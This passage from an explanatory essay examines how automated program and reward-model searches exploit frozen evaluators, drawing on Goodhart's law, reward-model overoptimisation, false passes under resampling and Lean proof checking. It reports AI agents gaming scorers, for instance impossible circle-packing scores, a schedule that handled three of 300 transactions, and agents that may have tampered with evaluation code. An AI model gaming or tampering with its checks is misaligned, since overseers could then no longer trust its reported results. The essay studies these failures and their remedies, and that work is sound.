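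Poudel and colleagues treat a program that fails the check as invalid, however good its answers are. Cheng and colleagues prefer to reduce its score, because a broken program may contain a good idea that a later edit can rescue. Both approaches can work, but the reduction has to be large enough that no exploit can outscore a valid program. For example, a 50 per cent penalty would have left the three-transaction schedule in first place.

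The best evidence for strict checks comes from the two geometry tasks in the audit, where none of the 240 runs ended with an invalid program. Checking can also take little extra computation. Oved and colleagues reran a program only if it would have set a new record, about six times per run instead of 200. They point out that even those reruns would have been unnecessary if the evaluator had stored one number for each candidate, the share of the task it had completed.

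People still have to write correctness checks, even easy ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that computer systems suit automated search partly because correctness is easy to verify, for instance by confirming that a load balancer has scheduled every task. They had also reported in 2025 that a Cloudcast program cut its costs by 90 per cent by not sending some of the data, but the Cloudcast scorer in the 2026 audit still accepted a program that sent none of it.

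### Restricted edits

Another remedy is to limit what the search may change. Cheng and colleagues compared searches that could rewrite a whole file with searches that could edit only marked sections, and observed that full rewrites made exploits more frequent and more subtle. The Cloudcast program that skipped data came from a full rewrite, as did a program that got around a limit on processor memory. With restricted edits, that limit could have been kept outside the sections the search could edit.

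Their evidence is a set of examples, with no rates for the two kinds of search, so it is hard to say how much the restriction helps. The restriction can also keep the search from finding good programs that need a different structure. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety.

Restricting edits protects the code around the candidate, but the candidate can still exploit a gap in the scoring rule through its ordinary output. The search for cache programs could change only a small module with two main functions. The exploit came from deleting one step in the selection code, the part the search was supposed to improve.

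### A second reviewer

Ishibashi and colleagues added a second AI agent that read each new program and decided whether it solved the problem or exploited the scorer. The search could not build new programs from those it flagged. The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so the sum cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Without the reviewer, searches with GPT-5.2-Codex, the stronger of two models, recorded scores above ten billion.

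With the reviewer, those searches ended with scores that were achievable. It flagged 7.8 per cent of the programs in one arrangement and 16.6 per cent in another, where the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. With the weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, it flagged none. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit scorers more often. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two models, one task and two runs of each arrangement.

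The reviewer did not lead to better packings. When the researchers discarded every score above 3, the stronger model's best result without a reviewer was 2.63599 in both arrangements. With the reviewer, it was 2.63599 in one and 2.63110 in the other. Reviewing also used part of a fixed budget, so the search tried fewer programs, and the weaker model did worse with a reviewer that had nothing to find. On this task, the one-line check for scores above 3 was as useful as the reviewing agent. But it would miss an exploit that scored 2.7, which a reviewer that reads the code might catch.

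A reviewer that decides which programs survive is also part of the evaluator, so a strong search may find dishonest programs that it approves, as happens with learned judges in general.

### Do patches only cover gaps already seen?

People usually patch a scorer after noticing an exploit, so a score from the patched scorer may depend on another gap that nobody has noticed yet. The experience of Wen and colleagues supports this objection, as do the results of a tool for AlphaEvolve's users. The tool uses a language model to check each new experiment for known kinds of exploit before the search begins. It caught many common ones, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that others still often appeared during the search, and describes the evidence for its tools as limited.

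The objection is weaker when people can write down everything the task requires of an output. A valid circle packing has the right number of circles, all inside the square, with no overlaps. An evaluator that checks the finished arrangement for those conditions and calculates the score itself leaves very few gaps to discover later. Oved and colleagues found no invalid winners with such an evaluator, but searches by Ishibashi and colleagues on the same kind of problem produced impossible scores. Since the geometry is the same, the difference must lie in the evaluators or in what the programs had access to. Ishibashi and colleagues kept the evaluation code in the repository where the agents worked, so in some of their cases the agents may have tampered with it.

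Weak-to-strong supervision does not allow a complete check of this kind. The task requires the labels to come from a strong model trained by a weak one, but a correct label is the same whether it came from that model or from running tests on the code, so no stricter check on the labels can tell the two apart. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' methods on new data sets, which would expose a method that relies on patterns specific to one data set. But running tests on the code would work just as well on new coding problems, so someone also has to read the method.

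## How the gap between score and goal grows with search

When nobody can check everything a task requires, the score contains some error. The same kind of error may do little harm in a search through ten candidates but ruin a search through a million. Whether it does depends largely on the size of the largest errors and which candidates have them.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them to control something. People more often quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

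David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of the law in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise them:

- *Regressional*: the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so choosing by the proxy also selects for the mismatch. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets some tall people who play badly.
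- *Extremal*: the search reaches candidates so unusual that the proxy no longer goes with the goal. Longer answers may be better up to a page and worse after that.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- *Adversarial*: someone games the proxy. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores gives the pupils the answers.

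The regressional variant is the closest to passing by chance, but fresh data may not expose its error. The coach could measure the players again and get the same heights. The causal variant resembles a shared regularity, since moving a camel onto grass doesn't make it a cow. The extremal variant also involves a pattern that holds in one range and fails in another, but the pattern fails because the search has moved to new kinds of candidate, even if the test data are unchanged. The adversarial variant resembles a scoring gap, except that a search can exploit a gap without an adversary. The program that scheduled three of 300 transactions came from an ordinary search for high scores, and it could equally count as extremal because its score was far outside the range of legitimate programs.

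### When half the score is error

In the simplest model of the regressional variant, each candidate has a true value, and the evaluator's score is that value plus an error. Suppose the value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average. Scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts for half of a score on average, so the winner's true value is about 2.3. The best of a million candidates scores about 6.9, of which about 3.4 is true value.

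More search still raises the winner's true value, from 2.3 to 3.4, but the gap between score and value grows by the same amount. The error also makes the search less efficient. A search with a perfect evaluator would find a candidate worth 3.24 among 1,000, while a search with this one needs about 250,000 candidates to do as well.

The more the error varies relative to the true value, the smaller the share of the winner's score that is true value. That share is the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the score. If the error has twice the standard deviation of the true value, it has four times the variance, so a fifth of the winner's score is true value.

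Decision analysts call this gap the optimiser's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value, without adjusting the estimates, should expect disappointment even if no single estimate is biased. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard normal error, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007.

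The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar paper from 2007, recalls that both papers made this adjustment using hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole set of options to judge how far to trust each estimate. In the model above, the adjustment halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the same candidate in first place. Shrinking changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a score of 5 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 1, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 2, so the candidate with the lower original score is the better choice.

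### Heavy-tailed errors

Shrinking can't help a search if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, as with financial returns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, choosing by score can, in the limit, be no better than choosing at random. This happens when the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. The average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold then falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises.

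To see why, keep the true values standard normal, but let the error exceed any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*³. A candidate can reach a score of 20 in two ways:

1. It has an average true value of 0 and an error of at least 20, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000.
2. It has an excellent true value of 3 and an error of at least 17, which has a probability of about 1 in 4,900.

To score 20, a candidate worth about 3 needs an error of about 17, while a candidate worth about 0 needs an error of about 20. The smaller error is only 1.6 times as likely, but candidates worth about 3 are 90 times rarer than candidates worth about 0. Almost everything that scores 20 is therefore an ordinary candidate with a huge error. If the error were normally distributed, an error of 17 would be more than 10²⁴ times as likely as an error of 20, so a candidate with a very high score would almost certainly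 have a high true value too.

The difference between the two kinds of error appears only when the search is large:

| Candidates tried | Winner's average true value, normal error | Winner's average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

A trial run with ten candidates would not show which evaluator was safe. The correlation between score and true value is higher for the unsafe evaluator, at 0.76 with the heavy-tailed error and 0.71 with the normal one, because most of the heavy-tailed errors are small.

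A score that correlates highly with the goal across all candidates can still mislead a search that keeps only the top scorers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. By that rule, if the correlation is 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14 per cent can already be counterproductive, and safely keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, the paper's formula suggests that a score with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative down to about the top one in 50 billion.

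Kwa and colleagues' reassuring results for light-tailed errors also assume that the error is independent of the true value. They give an example in which it is not. The true values are standard normal, and the evaluator is exactly right about every candidate worth less than −1 or more than 1. The candidates in between get a normal error with a variance of 4. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value, yet very high scores come almost entirely from these middling candidates. Kwa and colleagues say the winner's true value approaches 0 as the search grows. The limit should be 1, because even among middling candidates a slightly higher value makes an extreme score much more likely. Either way, the winner's true value levels off at a mediocre level, whereas with independent light-tailed errors it would have kept rising.

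### Optimising against a fixed reward model

The best-known measurements of this effect come from training language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then use its scores to improve the language model's answers. If the reward model doesn't change during this process, it is a frozen evaluator.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold reward of the results.

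They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, the language model itself changes, so that answers with high proxy scores become more likely. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold reward *R* followed these formulas:

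- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With best-of-*n*, the gold reward initially rises at rate α, peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Meanwhile, the proxy score keeps rising.

The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data, so the fit alone is weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with at most 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

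As the proxy model grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold reward could climb further before it declined. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference to over-optimisation. For models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

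Independent normal errors can't explain these curves, because under that model the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, in which continued optimisation produces answers less and less like the ones the proxy learned from. Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause, but Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They suspect that the errors depend on the true value, perhaps because answers that exploit the proxy tend to have features people dislike. Neither explanation is settled, because rare extreme scores are hard to find by sampling and the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have behaved differently from these two.

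Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed. A model can give ordinary answers almost all the time and, very rarely, one whose proxy reward is far too high. Its average proxy reward can then be arbitrarily high, while its divergence from the original model stays close to zero and its answers are no better than the original's.

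### What later work added

The 2022 experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, and its gold model would now count as small, but the basic pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the evidence supports a rise and fall more strongly than it supports that exact formula.

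Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but could not say by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any number of answers.

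That peak rose in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. √(log *M*) grows very slowly, increasing by only 40 per cent when *M* goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992), but *M* and √*M* fitted much worse.

They also proved an upper limit on the gain in true reward, in a simplified model where the rewards of different answers are independent and normal:

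σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes roughly log(*pM*), more optimisation can't raise this limit. In best-of-*n* sampling, *K* grows with log *n*, so doubling the preference data justifies only about twice as many candidates.

The theory explains why gains run out but not why they reverse. In the proof that the limit is nearly attainable, the proxy is the best estimate the comparisons allow. Its scores are right on average for whatever it selects, so the true reward levels off. For the true reward to fall, the proxy has to be worse than that, with errors the search can find. People training on real human preferences also can't locate the peak as Aouad and colleagues did, because they don't have a gold model.

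### Sampling until something passes

Many evaluators only accept or reject, as unit tests do for a program. A simple way to search against such a checker is to keep sampling answers until one passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often this works. Let *p* be the chance that a sampled answer is right, τ the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each sample is then both right and accepted with probability *a* = τ*p*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the samples are independent and the system submits a random one of those accepted, the chance that it submits a right answer after *N* samples is

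(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on *N*. The second is the chance that the checker has accepted at least one answer. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, so accuracy approaches the first factor but can't exceed it.

Suppose 10 per cent of answers are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so accuracy can't exceed 100/145, or 69 per cent. The system is right 55 per cent of the time with ten samples and 68 per cent with 30, and a million samples would add only about one more point. With 30 samples, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is right, but the checker can't reliably tell it from the wrong answers it also accepts.

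Voting among answers can stall in a similar way. Iyengar reports that on a set of problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the most common answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right for only about 43 per cent of the problems, although the samples included a right answer for 98 per cent.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for programs using HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks that each have an original version and an extended one with many more tests. They used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests to find which of the accepted programs were correct. One task, for instance, was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program rounded decimals to whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

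Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Several of these models therefore could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples. Iyengar instead measured the chance that a wrong program passes, and found that it was higher for stronger models on three sets of programming tasks. The two results are compatible because stronger models write fewer wrong programs.

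Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, which a ceiling alone would not cause. Each attempt is independent of the last, but the mix of tasks changes. Easy tasks get a right answer within a few attempts, so only the hard ones need many more. If 1 per cent of answers to a hard task are right, the checker in the example above has a ceiling of 17 per cent instead of 69. When Stroebl and colleagues weighted the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even with the cost of computation set to zero. The share of false passes rose much more gradually for some families of models, and they could not explain why.

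Adding more checkers does not always help, because checkers often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a smaller set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it increases the ratio of the chance of accepting a wrong answer to the chance of accepting a right one. This happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

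If the checker scores answers and the system submits the one with the highest score, drawing more samples can lower the chance of success on a single task. With enough samples, that chance approaches the share of right answers among those with the highest possible score. Suppose 30 per cent of all answers are right, but only 10 per cent of those with the top score are. Going from one sample to a great many then lowers the chance of success from 30 per cent towards 10 per cent.

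This gap does not arise when the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that verifies formal proofs. More samples then keep raising the chance of success on any task the model can solve at all.

### Is Goodhart's law only a slogan?

Goodhart's law is arguably too vague to be a law. Its usual wordings don't specify how much pressure is too much or what happens when a measure stops being good, so people can apply it after the fact to almost any failure. Strathern's version, taken literally, is also false in some cases. The score remains a useful guide even in a search through a million candidates if its errors are normally distributed, and the score was the goal itself when FunSearch looked for large cap sets.

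This criticism of the slogan is fair, but the mathematical results have definite conditions and can be wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation doesn't advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal version that doesn't assume the error is independent of the goal.

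When scores contain some random error, choosing the highest-scoring candidate is enough to make the score overstate the winner's value. The score can rise while the goal falls only under stricter conditions. Above some score, the higher-scoring candidates within the search's reach must be worth less on average. This can happen when errors are heavy-tailed, when they favour bad candidates, or when a gap in the evaluator lets bad candidates score far above honest ones. The search must also be strong enough to get past that score, and it must continue with the same evaluator after it does. If higher-scoring candidates are worth at least as much on average at every score, drawing more independent candidates never lowers the winner's expected value.

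A search can run for a long time against an imperfect proxy without meeting these conditions. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had language models design programs to solve 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, with as many variables as possible. For one experiment, experts wrote a fixed scoring rule that estimated, from each program's results, how much work it would need on puzzles with 2,000 variables. The researchers then checked the largest size at which the programs could solve more than half of 100 puzzles within a set budget. The starting program reached 453 variables. The search reached 1,280 after 56 new designs and 2,560 after 166, the best result of any configuration they tested. A second run with the same rule and settings reached 640 after 56 designs and was still at 640 after 166.

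## When a pass is evidence and when it is not

In the better of the two 3-SAT runs, the programs kept improving against a scoring rule that never changed, so a frozen evaluator alone does not make a result suspect. The full argument against trusting a pass, which Li and colleagues give in a few sentences, has five premises:

1. The evaluator stays fixed during the search.
2. Some candidates pass it without having the intended mechanism.
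3. The search can reach those candidates more easily than it can reach candidates with the mechanism.
4. The search follows the score and is strong enough to reach them.
5. No independent evidence about a candidate comes in before people accept it.

If the premises are true, an accepted candidate probably lacks the mechanism. But each premise is true of only some searches, so the argument is best used as a list of questions to ask about a particular search.

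### Blind and guided search

Whether "probably" is justified depends on what share of candidates have the mechanism and on the *false-pass rate*, the share of the other candidates that pass anyway. Suppose 1 per cent of candidates have the mechanism, 95 per cent of those pass, and the false-pass rate is 0.1 per cent. Out of 100,000 candidates drawn at random, 1,000 have the mechanism and 950 of them pass, while 99 of the other 99,000 pass. A passing candidate picked at random therefore has a 950/1,049 chance, or about 91 per cent, of having the mechanism. Drawing more candidates doesn't change this probability, as in Iyengar's formula for repeated sampling.

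Suppose the search uses the scores to improve its candidates, and this raises the false-pass rate to 20 per cent. The same 950 candidates with the mechanism pass, along with 19,800 without it, so the probability that a passing candidate has the mechanism falls to about 5 per cent. The test and the number of candidates are unchanged. In this model, a pass becomes much weaker evidence when the scores guide the search, but not merely because more candidates are tried.

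The number of trials does matter when nobody knows whether any candidate has the mechanism. Suppose the pool is equally likely to be the one described above or one in which no candidate has the mechanism. If someone draws a single candidate blindly and it passes, there is an 83 per cent chance that it has the mechanism. If someone draws 10,000 and presents one that passed, the chance is only 45 per cent, because even the pool without the mechanism would almost certainly produce a pass. Readers could tell the pools apart from the number of passes, which averages about 105 in the first and 10 in the second. A reported success is therefore more informative when it comes with a count of the attempts and the failures.

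### Frozen or incomplete?

One objection to the whole argument is that the problem comes from evaluators being incomplete rather than frozen. An evaluator is *complete* if it accepts only candidates that have the mechanism. Such an evaluator can stay frozen without doing any harm, and even daily changes to an incomplete one may never add a test for what it misses.

In the toy divisibility exam, using new numbers after every round would stop a list of memorised answers from passing. But if the new numbers came from the same lopsided pool and the same rule scored the answers, the shortcut "odd means yes" and the response "yes no" would still pass.

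Empty passes are therefore possible because the evaluator is incomplete. Freezing the evaluator makes them easier to find, because every score gives information about the same gap and that information stays valid. Li and colleagues accept that their adaptive tests do not rule out a stronger test, so their evaluator may be incomplete too. A complete evaluator is better than a changing one where someone can write it. In most of science nobody can, so it matters a good deal whether the search runs against the same test throughout.

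### Proof checkers

Some evaluators never give a false pass. Examples include the check on FunSearch's cap set and the proof checker in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel verifies every step of a Lean proof. Unless the kernel has a bug, any proof that passes is correct, no matter how many attempts failed first or how closely the search relied on the checker's results.

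OpenAI's large release of mathematics shows the difference this makes. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a version in Lean.

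OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof. Lean would reject a proof that depended on this kind of false step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that Lean has not checked, which are more than half.

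The evaluator for those results is whoever reads the proof, and a wrong proof can still convince a reader. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), which presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, OpenAI had acknowledged that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. This would make no difference to a theorem that Lean has checked, but for unchecked theorems it would help readers judge how often the model produces a convincing but wrong argument, provided that OpenAI included the rejected proofs.

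### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the statement it proves is the intended one. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review by the company noze of an earlier set of proofs from OpenAI, explains that a human has to check the translation of the published conjecture into Lean. A mistranslation causes no error message, and the resulting theorem is true but not the one intended. The main files in that set passed the mechanical checks, with no placeholders for missing steps and no axioms beyond the three standard ones, but those checks don't test whether the translation is correct.

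Such a mistake can be as small as one missing word. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the translator leaves out "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. A search that may prove or disprove the statement would quickly return a disproof, and Lean would correctly accept it.

Mistakes like this can make up a larger share of the successes than of the attempts if they make statements easier to settle, even when nothing steers the search towards them. Suppose a system tries 1,000 formal statements, of which 20 contain a slip that makes them easy. If it settles 90 per cent of the easy ones and 5 per cent of the rest, it gets 18 off-target results and 49 genuine ones. The faulty statements are only 2 per cent of the attempts but more than a quarter of the verified results.

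A person can check a statement and its definitions without reading the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer. Lean's public benchmark divides the work this way. A program verifies the solutions, and every new problem goes through a careful review before it is added.

A theorem can also be correct without offering much insight. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that passing Lean's check does not establish that a result is new or that the question was important. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of OpenAI's number theory manuscripts and found only seven relevant. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems.

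According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release maintains that mathematicians still need to understand arguments that machines produce. A pass from Lean shows that a theorem is true, so this objection counts against Lean as an evaluator only for people who want to know why the theorem is true. They still have to read the proof, and it may not help them.

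### Are shortcuts easier to reach?

In their image experiment, Li and colleagues deliberately made the shortcut easier to learn than the intended mechanism by giving each class of shape its own family of backgrounds most of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that shortcuts are usually easier to learn.

On a divisibility exam with a million numbers, a list of the multiples of 3 has about 333,000 entries, while the rule fits on one line. A search that changes one answer at a time will still build the list, because each new entry raises the score and a partly written rule may not. A language model would probably write the rule on its first attempt, because the rule appeared many times in its training data. Whether the list or the rule is easier to find therefore depends on how the search proposes candidates and whether the mechanism is already familiar. Familiarity can also mislead,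 as it may have when Chauhan's agent chose the textbook drag law.

Searches in particle physics provide a good example of high scores reached by using real structure in the problem. A *scattering amplitude* is a number from which physicists calculate how likely a collision between particles is to have a particular outcome. Different programs can compute the same amplitude at very different speeds. In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs*, Gu and Krippendorf (2026) had a coding agent rewrite such programs in three searches, each with its own frozen evaluator. A candidate scored zero unless its answers matched a trusted reference, in most cases to within one part in a million. The evaluator scored efficiency only for candidates that passed this check.

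The first search looked for a faster program for collisions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The winning program ran 805 times as fast as the original, averaged over 34 combinations of particle numbers. Earlier versions had gone through several known mathematical methods before reaching an existing formula for a special arrangement of gluons. Later versions reorganised that formula to reuse partial results. These methods may well have been in the model's training data, as Gu and Krippendorf acknowledge, but nobody had told the model which ones to use.

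They were concerned that the programs might have adapted to the particular particle momenta in the evaluators, so they audited the winners with fresh ones:

- The fastest program stayed ahead of the original and the earlier winners they tested in all 340 new cases, with an average speed-up of at least 859.
- The second search had looked for formulas with less cancellation between huge terms, which can ruin a calculation's accuracy. It had used 300 fixed points for each arrangement of particles. On 1,000 new points for one arrangement, a measure of severe cancellation was about 7 for the winner and 100 for the original, compared with 8 and 132 on the old points.
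- The third search had cut the arithmetic for 20 kinds of collision from 195 million operations to 4.1 million. The count was identical in 400 new evaluations. It had to be, because the evaluator rejected any program whose steps depended on the momenta.

This is a clear negative result, and the evaluators' design probably explains much of it. Each evaluator required correct answers before it rewarded anything else, and it rewarded something close to what the researchers wanted. The searches were also short, with 115 submitted candidates in total, so the audit cannot show what would happen after a million candidates.

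Testing with new momenta can show only whether the winning program depends on particular momenta. In all 34 timed combinations, the gluons with negative *helicity* (those whose spin points against their direction of motion) were next to one another. The program uses its fastest method only for that arrangement and falls back on older methods when those gluons are scattered among the others. This specialisation is visible in the code, but testing the same combinations with more momenta would not have revealed it.

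The winner's running time was almost constant over the range of gluon numbers that the evaluator timed, but trials with up to 256 gluons showed that it grows in proportion to their number. The third search reduced the arithmetic by a factor of 48, while the running time, which the agent never saw, fell by a factor of only 5.9, so the proxy exaggerated a real gain.

Gu and Krippendorf claim no more than this evidence supports. They call an evolved program "evidence, not explanation" and say that the audits do not establish that the results hold for other processes or for every number of particles.

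### Does stronger search find the mechanism more often?

The amplitude searches also support a more general objection to the calculation with 100,000 candidates, in which guidance could raise only the false-pass rate. A search strong enough to find shortcuts should also be better at finding mechanisms.

The objection is fair, but the share of candidates with the mechanism would have to rise from 1 to 67 per cent to bring the probability that a pass is genuine back to 91 per cent. Guidance raised the false-pass rate by a factor of 200, from 0.1 to 20 per cent, so the ratio of candidates with the mechanism to candidates without it would have to rise by the same factor. For a pass to be even slightly more likely genuine than false, about 18 per cent of candidates would need to have the mechanism.

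A rising score does not guarantee progress toward the intended mechanism. Agents that predicted equally well on EurekaBench differed in how many scientific insights they reached, and the search for activation functions found useful formulas, then moved on to ones that transferred badly. If a candidate can pass without the mechanism and outscore every candidate that has it, a strong search may find the mechanism and then discard it.

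Stronger search is more clearly useful to someone who has another good test. Suppose the 20,750 candidates that passed under guided search take a second test, which also passes 95 per cent of those with the mechanism and 0.1 per cent of the rest. About 900 candidates with the mechanism and about 20 without it pass, so the probability that a passing candidate has the mechanism rises from 5 to 98 per cent. This works only if the search never had access to the second test and the candidates without the mechanism do not pass it for the same reason that they passed the first.

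### Severe tests

Few researchers accept a candidate on its score alone. Most also read the code, plot the output or try the candidate on something new, so the premise that they have no independent evidence is often false. But a check adds little if the candidate would pass it even without having learned the intended mechanism.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this idea. In her view, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe* test, meaning that the data agree with the claim and the test would very probably have produced worse agreement if the claim were false. A candidate without the mechanism had a 99.9 per cent chance of failing under blind drawing but only an 80 per cent chance under guided search, so a pass under guided search is much weaker evidence.

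Mayo counts the way people arrived at a claim as part of the test. The toy divisibility loop ends with ten out of ten whether or not it finds the rule, so that score is no evidence that it found the rule. The same ten questions would be a fairly severe test of a program someone had written beforehand, because guessing gets all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts.

A test can still be severe after a long search. Mayo and the statistician David Cox contrast a hunt through many data sets for a significant effect with a search through a DNA database for a match to a crime scene. If an innocent person has a one in a billion chance of matching and the database holds a million people, the chance of any false match is about one in a thousand. The long search does little to weaken the test because false matches are so rare and nobody in the database can change their DNA after a near miss.

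Critics such as the philosopher Colin Howson have objected that a claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 candidates have the mechanism, and 95 of them pass. If each candidate without the mechanism has a 99 per cent chance of failing, about 999 of those also pass, so only about 9 per cent of passes are genuine. Mayo replies that severity measures how well a test has probed a particular claim, not how many claims in some pool are true. She has a point for a single scientific theory, because it is hard to say what the pool would be. An automated search has an actual pool of candidates, so anyone deciding which of them to trust needs to estimate both the false-pass rate and the share of candidates that have the mechanism.

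### Prediction and accommodation

Severity makes the value of a pass depend on how the search found the candidate. Many philosophers have denied that this history can matter. Their dispute is usually about *prediction*, where the theory comes before the evidence, and *accommodation*, where someone builds the theory to fit existing evidence. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table accommodated the elements known in 1869, but many people think it gained more support from elements he predicted, such as gallium, discovered in 1875.

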